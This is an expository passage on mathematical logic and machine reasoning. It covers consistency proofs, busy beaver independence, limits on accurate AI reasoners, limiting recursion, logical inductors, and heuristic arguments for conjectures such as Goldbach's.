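- One can prove Con(ZF) in a stronger system. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, gave a formalised proof in the type theory of Lean, assuming only that every statement is either true or false. But anyone who relies on this proof has to trust Lean's type theory, and if that theory is consistent then so is ZF. A person who doubts ZF has no obvious reason to trust the stronger system.
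- Set theorists have a picture of sets built up in stages, each stage containing the sets of things from earlier ones, and the axioms seem true of that picture.
- Mathematicians have used the axioms for about a century without meeting a contradiction, which is evidence of the kind one has for a scientific theory.

An AI system can cite all of these as well as a person can, but neither has a proof of Con(ZFC) in ZFC. ZFC does prove Con(ZFC) if we add an axiom that certain very large infinite sets, called subtle cardinals, exist. But BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state Turing machine for which even this stronger theory doesn't settle whether the machine halts.

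The 215-state machine is in one way an easy case, because we know which axiom would settle whether it halts. Much smaller machines may also be independent of ZF without our knowing an axiom that would settle them. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(215) could run the 215-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that ZF is consistent. So unless ZF is inconsistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215) or any later busy beaver number, as Aaronson explained for the 2016 machine.

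The smallest n for which ZF cannot determine BB(n) is between 6 and 215. The lower bound holds because a Rocq proof has settled BB(5) by methods that ZF can reproduce. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that the threshold is at most 20. In a 2025 reply to a reader in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he wrote that he had no idea where it lay but should lower his earlier guess. If he is right, some machines with tables small enough to fit on a postcard never halt, but ZF cannot prove this. Perhaps nobody will be able to say which new axiom to trust for such a machine.

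### Accurate and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's and Turing's methods directly to AI systems. They consider a system A that either answers a question or says "don't know", and define three properties:

- A is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- A is *trusted* by a group of people if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
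- A is a *human-level reasoning system* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a task, A has some chance above zero of solving it too.

They prove that no system has all three. In the simplest version, A always stops and uses no randomness, and the task is to say whether a program halts. They build a program that runs A on the program's own code. The program loops forever if A answers that it halts, and stops at once if A answers anything else.

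If A is accurate, it cannot answer "halts", because that answer would make itself false. It therefore gives some other answer, and the program stops. People who assume that A is accurate have just proved that the program halts, while A itself can never give that answer. A longer version covers randomised systems and systems that may run forever, by making the program inspect a record of A's computation instead of calling A. (bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* contains a close relative, a Turing machine that lists the theorems of a system and stops if it finds the theorem that it never stops.)

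The proof is correct, but the contrast between humans and AI systems is much weaker than it looks. The human proof assumes that A is accurate. A second program with the same premise can print the same proof, so the theorem distinguishes A from any person or machine that assumes A is accurate. A may also be able to derive "if I am accurate, this program halts", just as S proves "if Con(S), then G". Its only limitation is that it cannot give "halts" as the answer the program reads. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and they distinguish their aim from that of Lucas and Penrose.

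They also consider retraining A to handle the troublesome program. This produces a new system with its own troublesome program, as happens when one adds Con(S) to S.

Their definition of accuracy allows no errors, which excludes present language models. They have a version for calibrated systems, but their definition of calibration is unusually strict. If A says "halts" with probability p about some program, then that particular program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. Ordinary calibration concerns averages over many statements, so a system can be well calibrated in that sense while being confidently wrong about a few. Such a system could give either answer about the program in the theorem.

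### Can PA verify its own consistency?

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks that the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem is mistaken. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA), but argues that Con(PA) is the wrong formalisation of what David Hilbert meant by consistency. In his view, Hilbert meant a claim about each particular finite derivation, that it does not end in 0 = 1.

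PA easily proves each such claim. Artemov proves something stronger. He describes a program, which he calls a selector, that takes any number n and constructs a PA proof that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1. PA also proves that the selector always succeeds. Given a derivation, the selector works like this:

1. It finds a bound on the logical complexity of the formulas in the derivation.
2. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity. The selector picks the definition that fits the bound.
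3. It constructs a proof that every axiom used in the derivation is true under this definition, and that every step preserves truth.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true under the definition, the derivation does not end in it.

More complex derivations require stronger truth definitions, so these proofs don't combine into a single PA proof covering all derivations. PA proves "for every n, PA has a proof that n is harmless", whereas Con(PA) is the statement "every n is harmless". Deriving the second from the first requires a reflection principle, which Löb's theorem implies PA cannot prove.

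Artemov argues from non-standard models that Con(PA) asserts more than consistency. These models satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain elements beyond the ordinary numbers, and in some of them such an element behaves like the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no finite text. The standard reply is that the same argument would apply to every general statement in the language of arithmetic, including Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody thinks that the usual formalisation of Goldbach's conjecture is too strong. Non-standard models explain why PA cannot prove Con(PA), but they don't change what it means. When its variables range over the ordinary numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly if no finite text is a PA proof of 0 = 1.

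Artemov himself raises a second difficulty. A trivial selector checks whether n codes a derivation of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof that n is harmless. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves anything, so the selector writes out a proof that n is harmless anyway. PA also proves that this selector always succeeds, and the result would hold even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov excludes this selector by requiring that a selector come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. He fairly points out that defenders of the usual reading also rely on informal judgement when they reject contrived consistency sentences that PA can prove.

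But then any assurance comes from the informal argument, which uses induction to show that the induction axioms are true, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts them. The formal result also adds little for a proof-checking program, which can already tell that a particular derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1 by reading its last line. Nor does the method extend to stronger theories. Artemov reports a result by Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of anything stronger, so the method doesn't help with the 215-state machine.

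### The difficulty of finding short proofs

All these limits concern statements that have no proof in a given system. A machine can be just as stuck when a proof exists.

Given a statement and a number n, one can ask whether the statement has a proof in ZFC of at most n symbols. This problem is in NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check quickly. Here the certificate is the proof, and "quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem, where n symbols of proof count as size n.

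The problem is also NP-complete, meaning that a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. In another problem already known to be NP-complete, we are given a formula made of variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and must decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes it true. If such a choice exists, ZFC has a short proof of the statement "some choice makes the formula true", consisting of the choice and a calculation showing that it works. If none exists, ZFC has no proof of the statement of any length, provided that ZFC is consistent. So a program that could quickly detect short proofs could also quickly solve the formula problem.

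Unless P = NP, no program finds short proofs quickly in every case. Gödel raised the issue in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He wrote that if the number of steps needed to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n grew only like n or n², machines could take over answering mathematicians' yes-or-no questions.

Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, build a general argument on results of this kind. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and deciding what is provable has very high computational complexity, so they conclude that AI will not change the inherent difficulty of settling significant open questions. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that complexity results are about infinitely many instances and the worst among them, whereas mathematicians care about particular questions. As evidence,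 they observed that no automated method had settled a significant open question of Π1 or more complex form. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has removed that support. The complexity theorems still stand, but they don't show which individual conjectures are hard.

### Proofs too long to write down

Sometimes even the shortest proof of a statement is too long for anyone to write, so a better search would not help. This happens even in quite simple theories. Dean and Naibo describe work by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin on arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. A program can decide every statement in this theory, but infinitely many of them have no proof or refutation of feasible length in any system usable in practice.

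A stronger axiom can shorten such proofs enormously. Gödel's method gives an example. Let B be a sentence equivalent to

B has no PA proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

Let B be the statement that B has no PA proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If B had such a proof, PA could confirm this by a calculation and so prove that B is false, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, B is true, and every PA proof of it has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. PA does prove B, because there are only finitely many shorter texts and PA can check them all. By comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis has fewer than 10⁹ symbols, based on the 17.4 million lines that Aaronson reported and perhaps 50 characters a line.

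The argument in the last paragraph, once formalised, is a proof of B in PA + Con(PA). Its length hardly depends on the number in B. Changing 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ adds only a few digits to this proof, but it multiplies the minimum length of a PA proof by 10⁹⁰⁰.

Panigrahy and Sharan give a version of this for AI systems. Their program queries A on whether the program will run for more than T steps. If A answers yes, the program stops immediately, and otherwise it loops forever. If A is accurate, the program must run for more than T steps, because it stops only after A has correctly answered that it will run that long. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove in a few lines that the program runs for more than T steps, however large T is. A has to work for almost T steps before it can safely answer yes, because a quicker yes would make the program stop within T steps, and the answer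 would be false. The assumption that A is accurate plays the same role as Con(PA) in the previous example.

Gödel announced in 1936 that no computable function limits how much shorter proofs become when one moves from a system of arithmetic to a stronger one that can also refer to sets of numbers. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a simple argument that covers new axioms such as Con(S). For any statement P, the system S + Con(S) proves "Con(S) or P" in a couple of lines. S alone proves it exactly when P follows from S together with "S is inconsistent". If there were a computable limit on how much longer the proofs in S could be, a program could check every proof up to that length and so decide what follows from S together with "S is inconsistent". But if S is consistent, that combination is a consistent system containing arithmetic, and no program can decide what such a system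 proves.

A machine that accepts Con(PA) can prove some statements that PA leaves open, and it can settle some statements whose proofs in PA are too long to write out. Neither ability is evidence that Con(PA) is true, because a contradictory axiom would give a short proof of every statement.

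## Machines that guess, revise and converge on the truth

A machine can end up with the right verdict on every Π1 statement without adopting any new axioms. It only needs to be allowed, as Turing wanted, to give answers that may turn out to be wrong.

### Printing "true" until a counterexample turns up

Take the statement "program P never halts". A very simple guesser could handle it like this:

1. Print "true".
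2. Run P for one more step.
3. If P has halted, print "false" and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If P runs forever, the guesser prints "true" and never takes it back. If P halts, the guesser eventually reaches the step where P halts and changes its verdict to "false". Either way, its last verdict is right, after at most one change. The same method works for every other Π1 statement, with "check the next number" in place of "run P for one more step".

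This includes statements that are independent of ZFC. Given the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the guesser immediately prints "true". If ZF is consistent, this verdict is correct and the guesser never changes it, even though ZFC cannot prove it. The guesser doesn't depend on what ZFC can prove, because it never searches for proofs.

Nobody can tell from the output whether "true" is final. The slowest five-state machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, and until the last step the guesser gives the same output for it as for the 215-state machine. No program can compute how long to wait before relying on "true", because such a program would decide which programs halt.

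At any given moment, then, the guesser answers "true" by default for every statement it has not yet refuted, and answers "false" only when a counterexample proves the statement false. It cannot distinguish a program that will run forever from one that is still running but will eventually halt. This is not much better than the program that prints "true" 372 times, since the guesser improves on it only when it finds a counterexample.

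### Verdicts that change finitely often

In *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski* (1965), Putnam asked what happens to the notion of a decision procedure if the procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times. Given a number, the machine prints a finite sequence of yeses and nos, and only the last one has to be right. E. Mark Gold studied the same idea under the name "limiting recursion" in a paper published alongside Putnam's in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

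A question is computable in the limit if some machine can answer it by guessing and then revising its guess finitely many times, ending on the correct answer. The machine gives no signal that it has made its last revision.

Some statements need more revisions than a Π1 statement does. One example is "Goldbach's conjecture is true and program P halts". A guesser can start with "false", switch to "true" if P halts, and switch back if it finds a counterexample to the conjecture, so it changes its answer at most twice.

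The busy beaver numbers are a more striking case. A program can converge on BB(215) by running all the 215-state machines side by side and printing a new number whenever one halts after more steps than any that halted before it. With two symbols there are more than 10¹²⁶² such machines, but the number is finite, so the output changes only finitely often, and the last number printed is BB(215). If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215), yet this program converges on it. The program could run for longer than the universe has existed with the correct number on its screen, and nobody could tell from the output that the number was correct.

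A question is computable in the limit exactly when a program could answer it using a complete table of which programs halt. This covers much more than proof in any one formal system, but not all of arithmetic.

### Statements of the form "for every n there is an m"

The twin prime conjecture is that for every number n there is a larger number m such that m and m + 2 are both prime. No finite calculation could refute it, and finding more pairs doesn't prove it. If the conjecture is true, a guesser that printed "true" at each new pair and "false" until it found the next would switch between the two answers forever.

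A cleverer guesser might do better on twin primes, but no guesser converges on the right verdict for every statement of this form. Suppose that one did, and call it H. Write a program Q that runs H on the statement

Q prints infinitely many stars.

After each step of H, Q prints a star if H's latest verdict is "false". (Q can refer to its own code by Gödel's construction.) The statement has the right form, because it says that for every n there is a step m by which Q has printed n stars. Now consider what H does:

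- If H settles on "true", Q eventually stops printing stars, so the statement is false.
- If H settles on "false", Q prints a star at every step from then on, so the statement is true.
- If H never settles, it has failed to converge.

So H is wrong about Q, or never settles on an answer. Each guesser fails on some program of its own, which another guesser may well get right. No single statement defeats every guesser, since any statement will be judged correctly either by a program that prints only "true" or by one that prints only "false".

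A machine can still succeed in a weaker sense. It can look for a suitable m for n = 1, then for n = 2, and so on, and print "true" whenever it finds one. It prints "true" infinitely often if and only if the statement is true. But someone watching the output has seen only finitely many confirmations at any point, and a false statement can produce a very large number before they stop.

### Experimental logics

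In 1975 the logician Robert Jeroslow extended trial and error from single questions to whole systems of axioms, which he called experimental logics. In an ordinary formal system, a proof remains a proof forever, but in an experimental logic, a program checks whether a text counts as a proof at time t, and the result may change as t increases. The logic is convergent if each statement's status as a theorem or non-theorem eventually stops changing. The set of theorems is then computable in the limit. Hartley Rogers's machine with provisional axioms, which Lucas discussed, is similar.

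Some experimental logics can prove a sentence that expresses their own consistency. Suppose a program adopts the axioms of PA one at a time and searches for contradictions. When it finds one, it withdraws the last-adopted axiom that the contradiction uses. PA proves that the axioms the program never withdraws are consistent, since a contradiction among them would have made the program withdraw one. If PA is consistent, the program never withdraws anything, so its theorems are those of PA.

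This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because PA cannot prove that the program never withdraws anything. The consistency comes from the way the program describes its axioms, and the proof gives no information about which axioms survive. Allen Hazen suggested that experimental logics might be a good model of the human mathematical mind. In 2012, Martin Kaså saw some merit in the model but doubted that it has the consequences some people had hoped for about whether a mind can know itself to be consistent, and the example supports his doubt.

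No convergent logic can be consistent, contain PA, accept all consequences of what it accepts, and accept every true Π1 statement. So a machine that combines the simple guesser with ordinary logic, accepting every Π1 statement it has not refuted and everything that follows from those statements and PA, cannot be both convergent and consistent. To prove the general result, suppose that some convergent logic L had all four properties. Let R be a program that prints a star at each stage at which L accepts the statement F, where F is "R prints only finitely many stars".

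1. Suppose L settles on accepting F, from stage s onwards. Then "L accepts F at every stage after s" is a true Π1 statement, so L accepts that too. It implies that R prints infinitely many stars, which contradicts F, so L is inconsistent.
2. Suppose L settles on rejecting F. Then R prints no stars after some stage s. "R prints no stars after stage s" is a true Π1 statement, so L accepts it. It implies F, so L accepts F after all.

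The simple guesser avoids this problem only because it never draws conclusions from its verdicts. A machine that reasons from the statements it accepts, as a mathematician would, has to leave out some true Π1 statements, even if it can revise its verdicts forever.

### Credences as market prices

Mathematicians usually hold unproved statements with varying degrees of confidence, which they adjust as evidence comes in. Probability theory is the natural tool for this, but it doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. Its rules require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a provable fact of arithmetic, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who followed the rules would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

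In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, gave a four-part criterion for sensible credences. The criterion treats credences as prices in a market, and a program can meet it.

A slow proof search outputs more theorems each day. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

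Each day the machine sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents stands for a credence of 0.75.

A *trader* is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell at those prices. It must be efficient, meaning that it takes at most n^k steps on day n, for some fixed k. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

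A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if the trader's holdings would produce it under some way of labelling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far.

A machine is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Suppose a machine priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. Once the proof appeared, every further share would cost 50 cents and be worth $1, so the trader's profits would grow without limit and the machine would not be a logical inductor.

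Traders can also profit from statements that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. At least one of the two statements is true, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader that can repeat this deal forever exploits the market without predicting which statement is true.

The criterion is a weaker version of the requirement in an old argument for the rules of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that somebody who breaks those rules will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a requirement, because a bookmaker who knows just one theorem that you don't can take your money. Logical induction requires only that bookmakers with limited computing power can win no more than a limited amount.

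### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing one. It works roughly as follows:

1. List all efficient traders, by going through every pair of a program and a time limit and cutting off each program when it reaches its limit.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy with a budget of b dollars. The copy scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than b.
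3. Combine the copies into one supertrader. The copy of trader number k with budget b gets the weight 1/2 to the power k + b, and on day n only the first n traders take part.
4. On day n, find prices at which the supertrader could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the statements turn out.

In step 4, the supertrader's orders and the prices depend on each other, but a fixed-point argument shows that suitable prices exist. The argument uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the supertrader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the supertrader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm searches through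 fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

Across all days, the supertrader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The supertrader would receive a fixed share of that copy's unlimited gains, and all the other copies together could cost it at most $2. Its gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

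### What a logical inductor gets right

The credence in each statement converges as the days go by. If it swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting credences obey the rules of probability, with 1 for every theorem of PA and 0 for every statement that PA refutes.

A program could achieve that much by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor can become confident in theorems before they are proved. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be a list of theorems that an efficient program can write out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's credence in Pₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. They call this result provability induction. If the price of Pₙ on day n kept falling below, say, 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents, and start again.

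A slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though PA cannot prove that it always does. PA can prove this for each particular input, but perhaps only by running the program to the end, which may take vastly more than n days for input n. Each of these statements is short and easy to write down, so from some day onwards, the inductor's credence on day n in the statement for input n is close to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

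When a list mixes provable and disprovable statements and no efficient method can tell them apart, a logical inductor's credences in them approach the proportion that are true. If distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor's credence that a given digit is a 7 will be about 0.1 until it can calculate that digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two similar results about consistency, which hold for any computable function f, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, the inductor's credence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any other consistent system whose axioms a program can list. So if ZFC is consistent, an inductor that receives only theorems of PA will become confident that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. Likewise, if a program never halts, the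 inductor's credence that it halts within f(n) steps approaches 0.

Credences in independent statements instead converge to values strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose PA doesn't refute P. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a share in P when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and since PA never refutes P, each might still be worth $1. The trader would then be exploiting the market, so the price cannot go to 0. Similarly, the price cannot go to 1 unless PA proves P, because a trader could exploit the market by selling shares when the price is high.

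The inductor's credence in Con(PA) therefore never approaches certainty. The inductor can assign a probability close to 1 to each claim that PA has no contradiction up to some length, and a much lower probability to the claim that PA has no contradiction at all. Somebody who accepts Con(PA) can remedy this by conditioning the inductor's credences on it, which gives a logical inductor for PA + Con(PA), but the inductor does not itself make the decision to accept Con(PA).

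### Credences about its own credences

Turing and Gödel showed the limits of machines by using statements about the machines themselves, and the same method can be tried on a logical inductor. For example, a sentence can be true if and only if the inductor's credence in it on day n is below 0.8, so a high credence makes it false. As n grows, the inductor's credence in such sentences approaches 0.8, so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below 0.8. This is possible because traders' orders must vary continuously with price. If traders could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any other price, no price would balance their orders.

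A logical inductor also has a limited form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem denies to formal systems. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it roughly as follows: given that its credence in P will be above 0.95 on some later day, the inductor's credence in P today is at least about 0.95. The information about the later credence has to be slightly blurred, because with exact information the principle would fail, and should fail, for sentences like the one about 0.8.

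The inductor becomes highly confident that its later credences will be reasonable, but only in the long run and without proof. This confidence may be enough for a machine that has to rely on its own earlier or later work, but it is not evidence that the axioms behind the published theorems are true.

### How far the guarantees reach

The results on consistency cover only contradictions up to a given length, so they do not show that a machine working in PA can recognise that PA, or even ZFC, is consistent. If ZFC has no contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, PA can prove this by checking every text up to that length. Each of these statements is therefore a theorem of PA, and the results are cases of provability induction. The inductor assigns the statements high probability before their proofs are found, so in the terms used for AI systems, they are unproved within a budget.

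Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the simple guesser, which assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction, would satisfy both results. To show that a logical inductor does better, they also prove that, given an efficiently written list of inconsistent theories, its credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are enormously long. The simple guesser fails this test because it has to find each contradiction first.

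The companion result is about lists in which every theory is inconsistent, but an examiner would be more likely to mix consistent and inconsistent theories. If some efficient method separates the two kinds, the inductor's credences will eventually reflect it. Otherwise, the credences are not guaranteed to separate them at all. On a list that looks random to every efficient method, the credences settle at the base rate, so they are well calibrated but useless for telling the theories apart.

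Garrabrant and colleagues also make clear that their result on bounded consistency doesn't mean the inductor comes to believe Con(PA). Its limiting credence in Con(PA) need not be high, and may even be below one half. The crude guesser does better on this statement because its final answer is "true".

No computable design can combine the guesser's certainty about unprovable truths with the inductor's logical coherence. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner's credence in a true Π1 statement should approach 1 as it sees more and more examples. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this for every true Π1 statement and also have credences that obey the rules of probability in the limit. The same conflict prevents a convergent experimental logic from accepting every true Π1 statement.

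The guarantees also don't constrain a logical inductor's credences on any particular day. If all its credences on day 23 were replaced with 0, it would still be a logical inductor, because one bad day lets traders win only a limited amount. The same is true if its credences for the first billion days were nonsense. So no finite record of a machine's verdicts could show that it is or isn't a logical inductor.

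Nor can anybody supply a general rule for how long to wait. Suppose that a program could compute, for any statement P and any margin, a day after which the credence in P stays within that margin of 1 if P is a theorem. Then one could decide whether P is a theorem by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of P.
2. Look for a margin and a day, later than the computed one, on which the credence in P falls short of 1 by at least that margin.

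If P is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If P is not a theorem, its credence converges to a value below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which statements are theorems of PA, so no program can compute the waiting time.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. It has what they call "abysmal runtime", and nobody can direct it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. They also concede that its method of updating credences is not very transparent, so a high credence comes without a reason that a mathematician could examine.

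Even so, these theorems show that a machine can be right about statements it has not derived. For any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, the simple guesser converges on truths that the system doesn't prove. A logical inductor assigns high credence to theorems and low credence to refutable statements long before anyone could write out the proofs or refutations, whereas a program that always printed "true" would be wrong about the refutable statements.

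Whether this counts as recognition depends on how much long-run behaviour matters. The guesser never qualifies, because at any moment all the verdicts it gives without proof are the same. The logical inductor has a better claim, since its reliability on patterns that efficient programs can detect doesn't come from base rates alone. But the probability it gives a particular conjecture today comes with no guarantee. If an efficient strategy can estimate from a conjecture's structure how likely it is to be true, that strategy cannot exploit the inductor's probabilities forever. The theorem doesn't describe such a strategy or establish whether one exists for the conjectures that mathematicians care about.

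## Heuristic arguments for unproved statements

To judge a conjecture about primes, number theorists can pretend that the primes are random and calculate how often the conjecture should then fail. They believe it if the answer is close to zero. This is a heuristic argument, which estimates whether a statement holds, often by treating quantities as independent. A new consideration can overturn such an argument.

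### Goldbach's conjecture with random primes

By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln n whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The simplest random model treats each number n as prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others.

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, gives 4 × 10¹⁸ as the point up to which people have verified Goldbach's conjecture. For n = 4 × 10¹⁸, the model works like this:

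1. There are n/2, or 2 × 10¹⁸, ways to split n into two whole numbers, ignoring their order.
2. Since ln n is about 42.8, each part of a typical split is prime with probability about 1/42.8.
3. If the two parts are independent, both are prime with probability 1/42.8², or about 1 in 1,835.
4. So the expected number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes is about n/(2 ln² n), or 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

The two parts aren't quite independent. If one part of an even number is odd, so is the other, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similarly, when n is a multiple of 3 and p is not, n − p cannot be a multiple of 3 either, so even multiples of 3 should be sums of two primes in about twice as many ways as other even numbers. For example, 96 is a sum of two primes in seven ways and 98 in only three. Allowing for every small prime multiplies the estimate by at least 1.32, and Gowers calls the result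 remarkably accurate when compared with tables of actual counts.

A counterexample would be an even number for which every split fails. If the expected number of successful splits is m, the probability that none succeeds is about e⁻ᵐ. For n = 4 × 10¹⁸, that is one in 10 to the power of 470 trillion. Larger even numbers are less likely to fail, and the chances for all of them add up to only about 2,000 times the chance for this n. The expected number of exceptions beyond the checked range is therefore roughly 10 to the power of minus 470 trillion.

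A much shorter check would have been enough for this purpose, because the model predicts fewer than 10⁻²⁰ exceptions beyond 10,000. The later computations are valuable mainly because they test the model.

Goldbach's conjecture was still open in early December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version in September, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Such numbers include all the primes, but also others such as 8 and 12. Alexander Mangerel had proved this in 2024 only for sufficiently large even numbers, assuming a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Karazoupis's *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint of 4 December, treats the original conjecture as unproved.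 Karazoupis got six proof checkers to accept a deliberately misstated version, in which 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards.

### Gowers on reasons and miracles

The probability of one in 10 to the power of 470 trillion assumes that the model is right. Nobody is sure enough of the model to justify that much confidence in Goldbach's conjecture.

Gowers, following George Pólya's work of the 1950s, thinks mathematicians adjust their confidence in a roughly Bayesian way. If A implies B, and B turns out to be true, Bayes's formula gives

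P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B if A is false) × P(not A)].

Evidence strongly supports a claim only if the evidence would have been unlikely if the claim were false. Verifying that 10,000,000 is a sum of two primes hardly supports Goldbach's conjecture, because that would almost certainly be true even if the conjecture failed for some other number. Correct predictions of how many ways even numbers can be written as a sum of two primes are much stronger evidence for the random model of the primes, because they would be hard to explain without it.

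Gowers works through a smaller example with probabilities. Lines joining every pair of n points on a circle divide its interior into regions. If no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The count can't keep doubling, because a simple argument shows that it grows no faster than n⁴. The only polynomial of degree four or less that fits these five counts gives 31 for six points. Suppose someone is 75% confident that this polynomial is right, and thinks there is a one-in-six chance of getting 31 regions if it is wrong. Finding 31 regions should raise their confidence to 18/19, or about 95%.

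The formula needs starting probabilities, but it isn't obvious what a probability could mean for a statement that is already definitely true or false. Gowers proposes that these probabilities are really about whether certain *reasons* exist. According to his no-miracle principle, if something apparently miraculous happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be such a miracle. It would be an enormous even number n such that subtracting any smaller prime from n never leaves a prime. There would have to be a reason for this, and centuries of work on the primes have turned up no hint of one. Being confident in the conjecture means judging that miracles of this kind rarely have explanations.

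The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Someone who didn't know the relevant number theory would reasonably have expected it not to be so close, and been wrong. Advanced number theory explains why it is.

The principle must also be restricted to natural statements. Gowers considers the claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. Every computation that agrees with Goldbach's conjecture also agrees with this claim. But the claim can be false without a miracle, because the primes only have to keep behaving as expected. Gowers counts a statement as more natural the less it depends on arbitrary constants. He admits that he has no complete definition of a miracle and no justification for the principle beyond experience.

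### Truths that hold for no particular reason

On this account, Goldbach's conjecture would need a reason to be false, but it could be true simply because every large even number has so many chances to be a sum of two primes. Gowers credits Don Zagier with the related idea that many problems in number theory are hard because solving them means proving exactly what one would expect.

The physicist Freeman Dyson gave a purer example in 2005. He suggested that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. If the digits behave randomly, the chance of an exception falls so fast as the powers grow that, once the small ones are checked, almost no chance remains. Dyson believed, without proof, that the statement was true but unprovable because it had no deeper cause. If he was right, a program that can estimate probabilities can have good grounds for believing a truth that no accepted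 system proves.

Gowers does not discuss Gödel sentences, which are a different case. The Gödel sentence of PA is true for a good reason, which is that the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, but PA cannot express that reason as a proof. The sentence is equivalent to the more natural Con(PA), so it needn't matter that its dependence on an arbitrary scheme of code numbers makes it look unnatural. Gowers makes a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis, which looks natural only after one reformulates it.

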